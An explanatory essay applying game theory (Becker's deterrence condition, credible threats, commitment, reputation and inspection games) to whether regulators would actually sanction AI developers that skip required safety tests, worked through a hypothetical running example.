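# Will the regulator punish? Enforcement credibility when AI developers break the rules

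## The players, the order of moves and what makes a threat credible

Enforcement credibility is the degree to which those subject to a rule expect the authorities to punish violations. The idea comes from law and economics and from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes also depend on what others decide. It matters for artificial intelligence because legislatures, including those of the European Union and California, have begun to impose legal duties on the companies that train the most advanced models. Complying takes money and time, and a company that expects no punishment has little financial reason to comply.

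Most of the analysis concerns two players. The developer, or firm, is a company that trains or sells advanced AI models and must follow the rule. The regulator, or agency, is the public body that can inspect and sanction the developer. A sanction is any penalty for a breach, such as a fine, a restriction on what the firm may do, the withdrawal of a model from the market or the loss of a licence. The legislature writes the rule and sets the penalty.

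### What a breach saves the firm

Rules for AI developers mostly concern compute, testing or reporting. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, and a simple compute rule would require a licence for any training run above a fixed amount. A firm that starts without the licence saves the months it would have spent waiting for one. A testing rule might require a firm, before selling a model, to spend eight weeks checking whether it can help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. A firm that skips the checks saves the testers' wages and reaches its customers eight weeks sooner, which is usually worth more. A reporting rule might give a firm fifteen days to tell the agency about a serious accident involving its model. A firm that doesn't report saves a little staff time and avoids the bad publicity and closer supervision that could follow.

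Much of what a firm saves by breaking the rules is time. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) describes the firm's choice in much the same way, as one between developing safely within the rules and breaking them in a race to market. For the analysis, g denotes the firm's total gain from a breach, which combines saved wages, saved time and avoided embarrassment.

### The four moves

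In order of time, the game runs as follows.

1. The legislature writes the rule and sets the penalty, F.
2. The developer complies or breaches.
3. The agency inspects or does not.
4. If the agency has found a breach, it sanctions the developer or lets the matter drop.

The state therefore moves both first and last. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance* (Zhang, Yue and Fang, 2022) focuses on the first move. It treats regulation as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader acts first and a follower responds to what it sees. It proposes that the regulator lead in safety-critical fields and for highly capable AI, so that standards exist before firms act. The model has no separate move for inspecting or sanctioning, but a firm that reads a new rule will want to know what happens at move 4. By then the firm has already gained from breaking the rule, and the agency has to use money, effort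 and political goodwill to punish a past violation.

What each player knows also matters. When the agency decides whether to inspect, it does not know whether the firm has broken the rule, and when the firm made its choice, it did not know whether an inspector would come. Game theorists call such moves simultaneous even if one comes first, because the second player does not know what the first has done, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains. At move 4 the agency has proof of what the firm did, so inspection and sanctioning need different tools.

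### Becker's deterrence condition

The usual starting point is the economist Gary Becker's theory of crime. According to *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1968), a person commits an offence if its expected utility (the value he puts on each outcome, weighted by its probability) exceeds what he could get by spending his time and resources on something else. If the offence brings an income Y, the probability of conviction is p and the punishment is equivalent to losing f in money, the expected utility is pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y), where U converts money into utility.

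For an offender who is neutral towards risk, and so minds a one-in-ten chance of losing 100 exactly as much as a certain loss of 10, the formula shrinks to Y − pf. With g for the gain over complying and F for the penalty, a breach pays only when g is larger than pF. So the rule deters when

pF ≥ g

where p is the probability that the agency inspects a breach, proves it and punishes it. (If the two sides are exactly equal the firm has no preference, and by convention it complies.)

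A risk-neutral firm cares only about the probability of punishment, p, multiplied by the size of the punishment. A fine of 100 for one breach in five deters it as well as a fine of 1,000 for one breach in fifty, and the second needs far fewer inspectors. Becker concluded that if offenders are risk-neutral, society saves money by lowering p and raising the punishment to match. An offender who likes risk, however, responds more to a rise in the probability than to an equal percentage rise in the punishment, and the reverse is true of one who dislikes risk.

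*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same condition to a data-protection duty, using illustrative figures in crore (tens of millions) of Indian rupees. Complying costs a company 10 crore a year. The maximum penalty is 250 crore, the damage to its reputation would be another 100 crore, and there is a 15 per cent chance that a failure both occurs and ends in a sanction. The expected cost of ignoring the duty is then 52.5 crore, about five times the cost of complying, and complying would still be cheaper at any probability above roughly 3 per cent. The penalty in this example is large enough, but the probability could fall too low if the enforcing board lacks the resources to detect failures.

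p depends on more than resources. In Becker's model, society sets p by deciding how much to spend on police and courts, and it aims to minimize the total social loss from crime. The model has no separate agency with a budget and interests of its own. Becker does touch on this difficulty when he remarks that judges or juries may be unwilling to convict if punishments are very high, in which case p would fall as F rises. Alalawi and colleagues make the regulator a player in its own right, one that has to pay for monitoring and enforcement and may skimp on them to save money. On that view, p in the condition has to be derived from the agency's own gains and losses rather than assumed.

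### The running case

The rest of the argument can use a single invented example. A firm is about to release a model and is considering skipping the eight weeks of tests. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Symbol | Meaning | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| g | The firm's gain from the breach | 20 |
| F | The penalty | 100 |
| b | The agency's own benefit from a sanction | 15 |
| k | The agency's cost of bringing the case | 10 |
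| L | The political and economic cost the agency bears for sanctioning | 8 |
| c | The agency's cost of one inspection | 3 |

These figures are hypothetical, and later sections reuse them. The benefit b might consist of a reputation for firmness, a stronger bargaining position in the next dispute and the satisfaction of staff who believe in their work. It excludes the fine of 100, which goes to the treasury in this example. L stands for things like a minister's anger or the fear that investment will move abroad.

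Describing officials by their payoffs does not assume that they are selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a player's payoffs are supposed to represent everything that player cares about. The model therefore represents a conscientious agency by giving it a larger b.

With these numbers Becker's condition asks for a p of at least 20/100. One breach in five has to end in the fine.

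### Credible threats and backward induction

If an employee publishes the firm's test logs, the agency learns of the breach without an inspection. Bringing the case would leave the agency with 15 − 10 − 8 = −3 and dropping it would leave it with 0, so the agency drops the case.

A threat is credible if its maker would want to carry it out when the time came, and the fine of 100 fails that test here. In the *Award ceremony speech* for the 1994 prize in economics, Mäler called threats that fail it empty. He said this kind of analysis applies to several situations, including dealings between private agents and a government with a policy to implement.

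The firm can predict this by backward induction, that is, by solving the game from its last move. The agency would drop the case at move 4, so at move 2 the firm compares a gain of 20 from skipping the tests with 0 from running them, and skips them. The legislature should expect this at move 1. Writing a fine of 1,000 into the law would not help, because F is not part of the agency's sum of −3. If a larger fine caused a larger political row, L would rise and the sum would become more negative.

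If a threat keeps the firm in line, the agency never has to carry it out, so an older and weaker test of a stable outcome can accept the threat even if the agency would not follow through. That test is Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only its own. "The firm complies" and "the agency would fine any breach" form such a pair. The firm would lose 80 by breaching (a gain of 20 less a fine of 100), and the agency gains nothing by changing a plan it never has to carry out. The economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter test, subgame perfection, under which the strategies must also be the best available from every later point in the game, including points that the players never expect to reach. Backward induction applies this test to the running case, and the pair fails because the agency would not impose the fine after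 a breach.

The method assumes that players know everything relevant to their situation and use all of it. But no firm can look up an agency's b or L. It has to guess them from the agency's record, its budget and current politics. A firm that overestimates them may comply because it believes an empty threat, so a bluff can work for a while, probably until the agency first publicly drops a case it has proven.

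### Mixed strategies

We now bring inspection back and, for this paragraph and the next, set L to 0, so that the agency gains 15 − 10 = 5 from a sanction and its threat is credible. We also assume that an inspection always proves a breach if there is one. No fixed plan is then stable. If the agency always inspects, the firm complies, and the agency would have done better to save the 3 it spent on inspection. If the agency never inspects, the firm breaches, and the agency could have gained 5 − 3 = 2 by inspecting.

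A mixed strategy, in which a player picks among its actions with set probabilities, breaks the circle. In equilibrium, each side's probabilities leave the other indifferent between its options. The agency inspects one time in five, so a breach gains the firm 20 and costs it an average of 0.2 × 100 = 20. The firm breaches just often enough that an inspection's expected benefit equals its cost of 3. Neither side has to choose at random, as long as the firm cannot predict inspections. Some breaches still occur in this equilibrium, because an agency that expected none would stop inspecting.

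When L is set back to 8, there is no mixing, because an inspection would cost 3 and could only uncover a breach that the agency would then leave unpunished.

### Commitment

A commitment is an arrangement made in advance that removes the regulator's option of not enforcing, or makes that option worse for the regulator. The idea owes most to the economist Thomas Schelling, who saw that a player can gain by making some of its own options worse. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) gives the example of a general who burns the bridges behind his own troops, so the enemy knows that the troops cannot retreat.

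In the running case, suppose the statute requires the agency to defend publicly any decision to drop a proven breach, so that dropping the case has a payoff of −5 for the agency. At move 4 the agency then sanctions the firm, because its payoff from doing so is −3. The firm anticipates this and runs its tests, since skipping them would now bring a loss of 80 instead of a gain of 20. If breaches reliably come to light, as in the leaked-logs example, the agency incurs neither loss.

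The loss from a public defence has to be large enough, and the requirement has to be hard to remove. If the defence had lowered the agency's payoff by only 2, the agency would still have dropped the case. If a minister could waive the requirement with a telephone call, the firm would expect a waiver. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes, a player who loses little by backing out wins few concessions, so a commitment has to be permanent or carry a very large loss if reversed. Punishment doesn't have to be certain, however. A commitment to retaliate with a high enough probability also deters, and for this firm punishing one breach in five is enough. Another way to make the threat credible is to give the decision to someone with different preferences, as governments do when they leave monetary policy to an independent central banker. For an AI regulator, that would mean a decision-maker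 to whom L matters less.

### The order of the checks

Since the firm reasons from the last move, whoever designs an enforcement regime, or has to judge one, does well to start there too. Extra inspectors are wasted on an agency that would drop the cases they bring in. The checks then come in this order:

1. Whether the agency would sanction a proven breach, which depends on whether b − k − L is above zero.
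2. How often it has to inspect when each inspection costs c, and whether it would keep doing so.
3. Whether the agency's staff and any outside auditors gain more from reporting a breach than from keeping quiet about it.
4. Whether capture, meaning industry influence that bends a rule or its enforcement away from the public interest, has changed whom the enforcer serves.
5. Whether the threat still holds when several firms break the rule at once.
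6. Which penalties the agency would be willing to use and the firm would feel.
7. How the legislature can bind the agency in advance where one of the earlier checks has failed.

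## Working out whether the regulator would sanction a proven breach

The agency sanctions a proven breach only if its benefit from doing so covers the cost of the case and the political and economic cost:

b ≥ k + L

In the running example, the agency's benefit from winning is 15, less than the 18 it loses through case expenses and political trouble. It therefore won't punish a breach, and the firm skips its tests however large the penalty F is. To change this, the gap of 3 has to close, through cheaper cases, less political trouble or a larger benefit from winning.

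The agency also has to allow for losing in court. It incurs k whatever the courts decide, and the political row starts when it announces the sanction, but it gets most of b only if the sanction survives appeal. If it expects to win four cases in five, the expected value of b falls from 15 to 12, and the shortfall grows from 3 to 6. A firm can therefore weaken the threat just by hiring good lawyers, who raise k and lower the agency's chance of winning.

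### What goes into b, k and L

| | What belongs in it | Where an outsider can look |
|---|---|---|
| b | A reputation for firmness, leverage in the next negotiation, staff morale, credit from legislators and the press | Whether budgets and promotions depend on completed cases; how the agency's leaders talk about past sanctions |
| k | Investigators, technical experts, lawyers, years of appeals, other cases that have to wait | Staff hours and legal bills from past cases; how long appeals took; how many staff can read a test log |
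| L | A minister's anger, budget cuts, lost investment, harm to customers who depend on the model | Who can dismiss the agency's head; ministers' public statements; the firm's government contracts; what happened to the officials who ran the last big case |

Of the three, k is the easiest to estimate because agencies keep accounts of what they spend. Nobody keeps accounts of b or L, but past decisions give some idea of b − L. An agency brings a case when k is no larger than b − L, so b − L is at least the cost of the most expensive case it has brought and less than the cost of the cheapest proven case it has dropped. In the running case, b − L is 7. The agency would punish a late incident report if the case cost it 2, but would not punish the skipped tests because that case costs 10. An outsider who saw both decisions would know that b − L lies between 2 and 10.

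This works only if b and L are roughly the same from case to case, and often they aren't. A case against the country's largest AI company brings the regulator more credit than a case against a start-up, and much more trouble, so the comparison should stick to firms of similar size. A new AI regulator has no past cases, and the nearest substitute is probably the record of other agencies under the same minister, which is a weak guide.

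Older fields of regulation have longer records. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, studied water pollution by American paper mills. Local regulators have wide discretion over whether and how severely to punish a violation, and Shimshack and Ward expect local politics and the local economy to affect these decisions. Between 1988 and 1996, the mills in their data committed 423 violations, and the authorities imposed 24 fines. This suggests that b was usually less than k + L, although some of the violations were probably too minor to be worth pursuing.

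### Time inconsistency

An agency need not be timid or cynical to drop a case. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that the same problem arises for a policymaker who wants exactly what society wants and understands the effects of every action. They call a policy consistent if, in each period, the policymaker makes the best decision given what people have already done, and expects later decisions to follow the same principle. But people act early on what they expect the policymaker to do later. A policymaker who takes those early actions as given when the later decision arrives ignores the effect that the expected decision had on them.

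They show this with two periods. Let x₁ and x₂ be what firms do in each period, π₂ the policy in the second, and S the value of the whole outcome to society. A consistent policymaker chooses π₂ by its effects in the second period alone. A policymaker choosing the whole plan in advance would add another term:

(∂x₁/∂π₂) × (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ × ∂x₂/∂x₁)

The first factor is how much firms change their early behaviour when they expect a different later policy. The factor in brackets is the value of that early behaviour to society, both directly and through its effect on x₂. The consistent policy is the best one only if at least one factor is zero. Under a testing rule, neither is likely to be zero, because firms test more when they expect a sanction and the public is better off when they do.

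Suppose releasing an untested model does the public an expected harm of 50. If the firm believes before the release that it would be punished, it runs its tests, so the threat prevents that harm without any loss, because there is no case to bring. After the release, a sanction cannot undo the harm and still brings a net loss of 3. Even if b, k and L measured society's gains and losses instead of the agency's, dropping the case would then be the better choice, although the threat was well worth making beforehand.

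Kydland and Prescott give the example of a flood plain. The government would like nobody to build there, but once houses are built, it is worth paying for dams and levees to protect them. People expect this protection, so they build the houses. A widely used AI model presents a similar problem. An order to withdraw it in the first week after release would inconvenience a few customers, but a year later hospitals and software companies may depend on it, which would make L larger.

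Their other example is patents, where governments have mostly avoided the trap. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone use it freely. Hardly anyone proposes this, because people can see that it would discourage future inventors, so the debate is about how long a patent should last. Governments choose patent policy as a rule and judge it by the behaviour it produces. They could treat sanctions the same way, but each case reaches the agency separately, after the damage is done, with its own costs and political pressure.

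Kydland and Prescott's policymaker takes the whole future into account, so short-sightedness is not the cause. The problem is that nothing makes a later policymaker consider how the expectation of his decision shaped choices that people have already made. Devices that bind the agency in advance are meant to fill this gap. The problem is familiar outside AI, too. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* lists prudential regulation, the supervision of banks' financial soundness, among its main examples, along with monetary policy and taxes.

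### AI models that leave out the last move

Some formal models of AI regulation avoid the question of whether the regulator would punish by assuming that it is bound by its earlier choice. In the leader-follower game of Zhang and colleagues, when the regulator leads, its choice stays in force whatever the firm then does. They cite a theorem that a leader can do at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the same game. That advantage depends on the leader being unable to change its choice, so a legislature that moves first and then leaves punishment to an agency may not have it.

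Their framework has a second setting, for civil uses of AI, in which the firm leads and the regulator follows. This is closer to move 4, where the regulator does whatever suits it best once the firm has acted, and the firm plans for that.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) also leaves out the regulator's decision whether to punish. It studies a developer of a general-purpose model and a specialist who adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The regulator sets a minimum safety level for one or both of them. The developer invests in safety first, the specialist adds to it, and they share the revenue. A firm can meet the minimum or stay out of the market, but it cannot sell a product that falls below the minimum and risk being punished.

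Laufer and colleagues' main result is that a weak minimum on the specialist alone can make the final product less safe. In a simple version, revenue equals the final level of safety and is split equally, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. With no regulation, the developer brings safety to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.5, and each earns 0.1875. Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to reach 0.4. If the developer invests nothing, the specialist can still make a profit of 0.04 by reaching 0.4 alone. The developer then collects half the revenue, 0.2, at no cost. This is more than 0.1875, so the developer invests nothing and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4. They prove that, with costs of this form, some weak minimum has this effect however the two firms divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share.

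Setting minimums for both firms can have the opposite effect. If the developer has to reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and each firm earns 0.25. The firms would have liked to agree on this without a regulator, but the developer could not trust the specialist to reach 1, because once the developer has invested, the specialist earns more by stopping at 0.75. Laufer and colleagues therefore describe regulation as a commitment device, and suggest this may be why some companies ask for it.

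These effects all depend on firms expecting punishment. If the specialist expects no punishment, the weak minimum does no harm. If the developer invested nothing, the specialist would stop at 0.25 and the developer would receive only 0.125, so the developer goes back to investing. But the benefit of the two strong minimums also disappears, because nothing holds the specialist to 1.

The specialist would gain 0.0225 by ignoring the weak minimum and 0.0625 by ignoring the strong one. If the expected penalty (the probability of punishment times its size) falls between these gains, say at 0.04, the specialist obeys the weak rule, which lowers safety, and breaks the strong one, which would have raised it. Laufer and colleagues do not consider expected penalties, and these figures come from one set of values in their formulas. Still, the result is a reason to check a standard's level and target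 before spending money on making firms believe it will be enforced.

### When the agency has to face the next firm

So far the agency has dealt with one breach and gone home. A real agency will meet other firms, and the same firms again. Suppose that letting this breach pass would end deterrence for good, and that deterrence is worth 1 to the agency in every later year. Let δ, the discount factor, be today's value of a payoff of 1 next year. The deterrence at stake is then worth

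δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ)

and the agency will accept the net loss of 3 if δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 3, which means δ ≥ 0.75.

A public body can fail this test even if it can borrow cheaply and expects to exist for decades, because δ also has to reflect the chance that the agency won't be there to benefit from its reputation. With interest at 5 per cent and a 20 per cent chance each year that a new government abolishes the agency, δ is 0.8/1.05, or about 0.76, which is just high enough to make the threat credible. If the yearly chance of abolition is 25 per cent, δ falls to about 0.71 and the agency drops the case.

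An agency's decisions also depend on the officials who make them. An official who will leave in two years and cares only about his own time in office counts at most two years of deterrence. That deterrence is worth at most 2 to him, even if he is perfectly patient, so he won't accept a loss of 3. With a δ of 0.9, he would need four years left in the job to accept it.

The calculation also assumes that firms treat one dropped case as the end of deterrence and one sanction as a sign of more to come, though they need not. *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) studies an established company facing new competitors. It finds that a credible threat is easy to construct when the challengers never stop coming, but that the same game has many other equilibria, so repetition makes a believed threat possible but doesn't guarantee it.

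### The chain-store paradox

A known final date makes enforcement even less credible. Suppose the agency's statute expires after ten years and one firm releases a model each year. In year ten the agency has no later firm to deter, so it would drop a proven breach, and that year's firm skips its tests. Since that breach will happen whatever the agency does in year nine, a sanction in year nine would deter no one, and the agency drops that case too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so no firm ever complies. An official with a fixed term has the same problem if firms know when he leaves and expect each successor to decide for himself.

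Selten described this puzzle in 1978 with a chain store that has branches in many towns and meets a possible competitor in each, one after another. A price war loses the store money in that town. Intuitively, the store would fight the first few competitors anyway to frighten off the rest, and Selten himself found this plausible. But backward induction implies that the store never fights and every competitor enters.

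Milgrom and Roberts trace the paradox to an extreme assumption about what the players know. Everyone has to know that the store does better by sharing a market than by fighting, know that everyone else knows it, and so on without end. Under that assumption, even if the store had fought every competitor so far, the next one would still expect it to give way.

The result changes completely if competitors think there is a small chance that the store enjoys a fight, as Kreps and Wilson (1982) show in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*. In their example, a competitor gains 0.5 if the store gives way and loses 0.5 if it fights. A competitor with n markets left to play, including its own, stays out if it puts the chance that the store enjoys fighting above 0.5ⁿ. The chance needed to keep competitors out therefore halves with each additional market still to come. If competitors start at one in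 ten, all of them stay out until only three markets remain. If they start at one in a thousand, about ten remaining markets are enough to keep them out. A store that doesn't enjoy fighting still fights early challengers, because giving way even once would reveal its type and all later competitors would then enter.

Near the end, a weak store starts choosing at random whether to fight. If a competitor enters when three markets are left, a weak store fights one time in three. A fight then raises competitors' estimate of the chance that the store is tough from one in ten to one in four, because a tough store always fights and a weak one only sometimes does.

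A tough regulator is one whose b is at least k + L. Once firms think they might be facing one, the size of F matters again. The firm in the running case has 20 to gain and 100 to lose, so a one-in-five chance that the regulator is tough will deter it, even in the last year, when a weak regulator would certainly drop the case. If F were 1,000, a one-in-fifty chance would be enough. A large penalty on paper won't deter a firm that is sure the regulator is weak, but it can deter a firm with some doubt, provided it doesn't increase L so much that no regulator would use it.

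The regulator must still be patient. Kreps and Wilson find that a weak store gives in to the first challenger if it discounts the future heavily enough. With the running case's amounts, the threshold is again 0.75. Milgrom and Roberts find that a reputation is worth more when its owner has longer to use it and cares more about later years.

Firms' uncertainty about what other firms believe can also be enough. Kreps and Wilson report a point made by Milgrom: the store's reputation can survive even if every competitor privately knows that it is weak, as long as each is unsure whether the others know. Similarly, even if the lawyers at every AI company have concluded that an agency will never fine anyone, the agency may still have some deterrent effect because each company is unsure what the others have concluded. A minister who announces on television that there will be no fines would end both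 that uncertainty and the deterrence that depends on it.

The large AI developers are few and come back to the same regulator with each new model. Kreps and Wilson also consider a similar case, in which a single competitor returns repeatedly and has its own reputation to protect. The store then doesn't know whether this competitor would keep entering even if retaliation were certain. Each side may keep up a fight that loses it money, waiting for the other to give in. A developer that contests every notice through every court may be doing this. An agency should therefore expect its first cases against large firms to cost more than later ones, and needs a budget that can cover them.

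### Evidence from paper mills

The reputation models assume that firms watch how a regulator treats others and revise their expectations. Shimshack and Ward tested this outside AI by following 217 large paper mills under 23 permitting authorities, which were either state agencies or regional offices of the federal Environmental Protection Agency. Each mill had to report its discharges every month, so Shimshack and Ward could see violations even without an inspection.

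Their main analysis uses 32,953 observations from 1990 to 1996, each recording one pollutant from one pipe in one month. They separated two possible effects of a fine by checking whether the authority had fined any mill in the previous year, and whether it had fined the mill being observed. They also allowed for the mill's size, its earlier emissions, the state, the season and inspectors' tendency to visit mills they already suspect.

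A fine on one mill reduced the probability of a violation across the whole state by about 64 per cent in the following year. The estimates for individual fines ranged from 31 to 75 per cent. Any additional effect on the fined mill was too small to distinguish from zero. Other mills responded almost as strongly, as one would expect if they were learning about the regulator. The fines were modest, averaging $48,000 and going as low as $500. Formal orders and notices without fines had no detectable effect, and an additional inspection reduced violations much less than an additional fine.

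The estimate rests on only 24 fines from eight authorities, and violations were rare, at a little over 2 per cent of mills in an average month. A state may impose a fine while it is becoming stricter in other ways that the data do not record, and those changes could account for some of the improvement. The mills reported their own discharges, but Shimshack and Ward compared months with and without an inspector present and found no sign of false reporting.

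The effect also wears off. In the second year the estimated reduction was about 27 per cent, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. This undermines the calculation that gave δ ≥ 0.75, which assumed that one sanction preserves deterrence for ever. If the running case followed the mills, a sanction would give the agency 0.64 of a year's deterrence and then 0.27 of another, a total of less than 1 against a loss of 3. The agency would impose the fine only if it valued a full year of deterrence at more than 3. This may partly explain why authorities do not fine mills more often, a question Shimshack and Ward raise at the end of their paper.

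How much of this carries over to AI is uncertain. One important difference is that the mills did similar things under similar limits and reported on them every month, so a fine on one was easy for the others to interpret. An AI developer that sees a rival fined for a late incident report may learn very little about what would happen if it skipped eight weeks of tests. The small number of AI developers is probably not the obstacle, since the average authority in the study had only about nine mills.

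### Signs that firms do not believe the threat

The agency's public responses to proven breaches are better evidence of whether it would punish another one than the number of sanctions or the rate of compliance. A low number of sanctions proves nothing by itself, because a threat that works never has to be carried out. Firms may run tests because their customers or insurers insist on them, so high compliance doesn't prove that they expect the regulator to punish breaches. But if the agency regularly answers proven breaches with a warning, and repeated breaches with another warning, firms will have learned to expect only warnings.

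Differences between duties are informative too. Suppose developers file every cheap report on time and keep missing the expensive tests, although the penalty is the same for both. They are then probably obeying the rules that cost them little and ignoring the rest, which suggests that the expected penalty lies somewhere between the two costs. (The tests may also just be harder to do, so it is worth asking whether firms that could easily afford them skip them as well.)

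A firm's preparations are harder to fake than its public statements. A firm that expects a penalty for a breach has reason to consult its lawyers before a release, set money aside and give someone the power to delay the launch. A firm that breaks a rule openly, or announces a release date that leaves no room for the required tests, presumably expects no penalty. Lobbying can mislead an observer, because a company that spends heavily to reduce a penalty probably thinks it might have to pay it. If the lobbying stops and the breaches continue, the company may no longer take the threat of a penalty seriously.

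Finally, firms' reactions to the first real fine indicate what they had expected from the regulator. If compliance jumps at companies the agency took no action against, as it did among the paper mills, they had expected weaker enforcement. If breaches stay common, firms probably regard the fine as a one-off or as cheaper than obeying the rule.

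## Deciding how often to inspect when inspection is costly

An agency that would not punish a breach has no reason to look for one. In the running case, the agency's net gain from catching a breach, B = b − k − L, is −3, so it never inspects and the firm skips its tests. Suppose a reform raises b from 15 to 33 by making sanctions more valuable to the agency. B is then 33 − 10 − 8 = 15, and the agency would punish any breach it could prove. But each inspection still costs it 3, and it doesn't know beforehand whether there is a breach to find.

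### The inspection game

If an inspection always proves a breach, the payoffs are as follows, with the firm's first and the agency's second.

| | Agency inspects | Agency does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Firm breaches | −80, 12 | 20, 0 |
| Firm complies | 0, −3 | 0, 0 |

As in the earlier example with L at 0, the only equilibrium is in mixed strategies. Let p be the share of releases that the agency inspects. The firm's average gain from a breach, g − pF, is zero when

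p* = g/F = 20/100 = 0.2

Let q be the share of releases in which the firm breaches. An inspection brings the agency qB − c and staying at home brings it 0, so the agency is indifferent when

q* = c/B = 3/15 = 0.2

The two rates are equal only because of the numbers chosen. The agency catches a breach in 4 per cent of releases (0.2 × 0.2), and four breaches in five go unpunished. The agency breaks even because five inspections cost 15 and, on average, one of them finds a breach worth 15.

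### Tsebelis's argument about penalties

The inspection rate depends only on the firm's gain g and the penalty F, while the breach rate depends only on the agency's payoffs, c and B. So if the legislature doubles the fine to 200, the inspection rate falls to 0.1 and the firm still breaches in one release out of five.

Tsebelis (1989) makes this argument in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*. A driver who wants to speed can't treat the chance of meeting the police as fixed, like the chance of rain, because the police respond to how much speeding there is. Tsebelis calls the mistake of treating a rational opponent like the weather the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, and he thinks the economic theory of crime that began with Becker rests on it. A higher fine may well reduce speeding at first, but the police then find fewer offenders and patrol less, drivers notice, and speeding returns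 to its old level.

Rewards for good behaviour have the same weakness in his model. If a government paid half the cost of AI developers' tests, g would fall to 10, and the agency would respond by inspecting half as often. Tsebelis (1990) uses the argument in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* to criticise both those who want heavier penalties and those who want better social conditions.

The running case shows which reforms would reduce breaches on this view.

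| Change | Inspection rate | Breach rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| F doubles to 200 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| g halves to 10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| c halves to 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| L falls from 8 to 0 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| F doubles and L rises from 8 to 13 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The last row should worry anyone drafting a statute. If a bigger fine also causes a bigger political dispute, the agency gains less from each sanction. It then needs a higher chance of finding a breach before an inspection is worthwhile, so breaches become more common.

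The result holds only if the fine exceeds g. Otherwise, the firm will breach even if it expects an inspector every time. The result also applies only after both sides have adjusted, which could take a long time for an agency that sees a few large releases a year. In this model, a higher fine reduces inspection costs but does not improve safety.

Tsebelis argues that the equilibrium doesn't require perfectly informed players. Slight uncertainty about the other side's payoffs leaves the rates almost unchanged, and people who switch to whatever has been working better can also support the same equilibrium.

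### Objections to the argument

The agency's payoffs in this example do not include the fine. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) uses a version in which the inspector collects the fine, and there the violation rate falls as the fine rises. If the agency in the running case kept the fine of 100, B would be 115 and the breach rate would be under 3 per cent. Doubling the fine would roughly halve that rate. Tsebelis's result therefore depends heavily on who receives the fine, though funding an agency from its fines has drawbacks of its own.

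Two political scientists objected to the set-up of Tsebelis's game in *Crime and Punishment: Are One-Shot, Two-Person Games Enough?* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990). William Bianco thought that the police and the public should meet repeatedly in the model instead of once. Peter Ordeshook thought that a game with only two players could not model law enforcement properly, and also accused Tsebelis of technical errors. Tsebelis defended his original analysis.

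Bianco's objection matters a lot for AI, because an agency that expects to deal with a firm again may consider what the firm will conclude from its inspections, and so inspect more than the current chance of a breach justifies. The formula q* = c/B leaves that motive out. Ordeshook's objection matters too, because an inspector who spends a month at one developer can't inspect the others during that time, and a firm's temptation to breach may depend on what its rivals are doing.

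Paper mills responded to fines on their neighbours, which does not fit the simple game well, because in that game every mill would already know how often its regulator inspected and punished. But Shimshack and Ward's study does not directly test Tsebelis's claim, because the authorities in that study could learn of violations without inspecting. A proper test would raise the penalty, leave the inspectors' own rewards unchanged, and measure both the inspection rate and the breach rate over time.

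Kolokoltsov and colleagues mention a later study by Pradiptyo that rebuilt the game with mostly British evidence and, like Tsebelis, found that more severe punishment makes enforcement less likely.

The two rates may also never settle. *Cutting Corners or Saving Lives* (Polyak and Zdyrski, 2026) models American drug companies and their regulators. It assumes that inspecting spreads among regulators only while enough firms are breaking the rules to justify its cost, which is again the condition qB > c. When most firms comply, inspection declines, more firms break the rules, and inspection rises again. Without public pressure, this cycle continues indefinitely in the model.

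Polyak and Zdyrski fitted the model to indices for 2010 to 2024, in which compliance falls from 0.85 in 2016 to 0.60 in 2020 and 0.25 in 2024. The fit is weak evidence for the model because they estimated eight constants from eight observations of each index, taken two years apart, and used their own judgement to set the weights of recalls, warning letters and audits in the compliance index.

Their model does include the burden an inspection places on an honest firm, which the running case has ignored. Suppose an inspection delays a compliant developer's release and costs it 20, while a firm caught breaching pays only the fine. An inspection then costs a breaching firm only 80 more than an honest one, so the agency has to inspect a quarter of releases (20/80) instead of a fifth. If the delay cost as much as the fine, no amount of inspection would deter anyone.

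### Announcing a rate and keeping to it

The agency can avoid this equilibrium if it can commit to an inspection rate before the firm decides. If it announces that it will inspect 21 of every 100 releases, chosen at random, and the firm believes it, a breach brings the firm 20 − 0.21 × 100 = −1 on average, so the firm runs its tests every time. Breaches fall from 20 to none, with only one more inspection per 100 releases than in the equilibrium.

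Game theorists call this inspector leadership. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, credits the idea to Michael Maschler's work in the 1960s, when arms control was a main use of these models. Only the inspector can lead, because a party with a legal duty can hardly announce how often it plans to violate that duty. In von Stengel's analysis, the inspector commits to the same rate it would have used without the commitment, 0.2 in the running case. At that rate the firm is indifferent between complying and violating, but it complies, because otherwise the inspector could raise the rate slightly and make compliance the firm's better choice.

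Becker's reasoning also applies again when the agency leads. With a fine of 200, the agency could announce an inspection rate of 0.105, spend half as much on inspections and still face no breaches. Tsebelis's result therefore depends on the agency being free to inspect less whenever it finds fewer violations.

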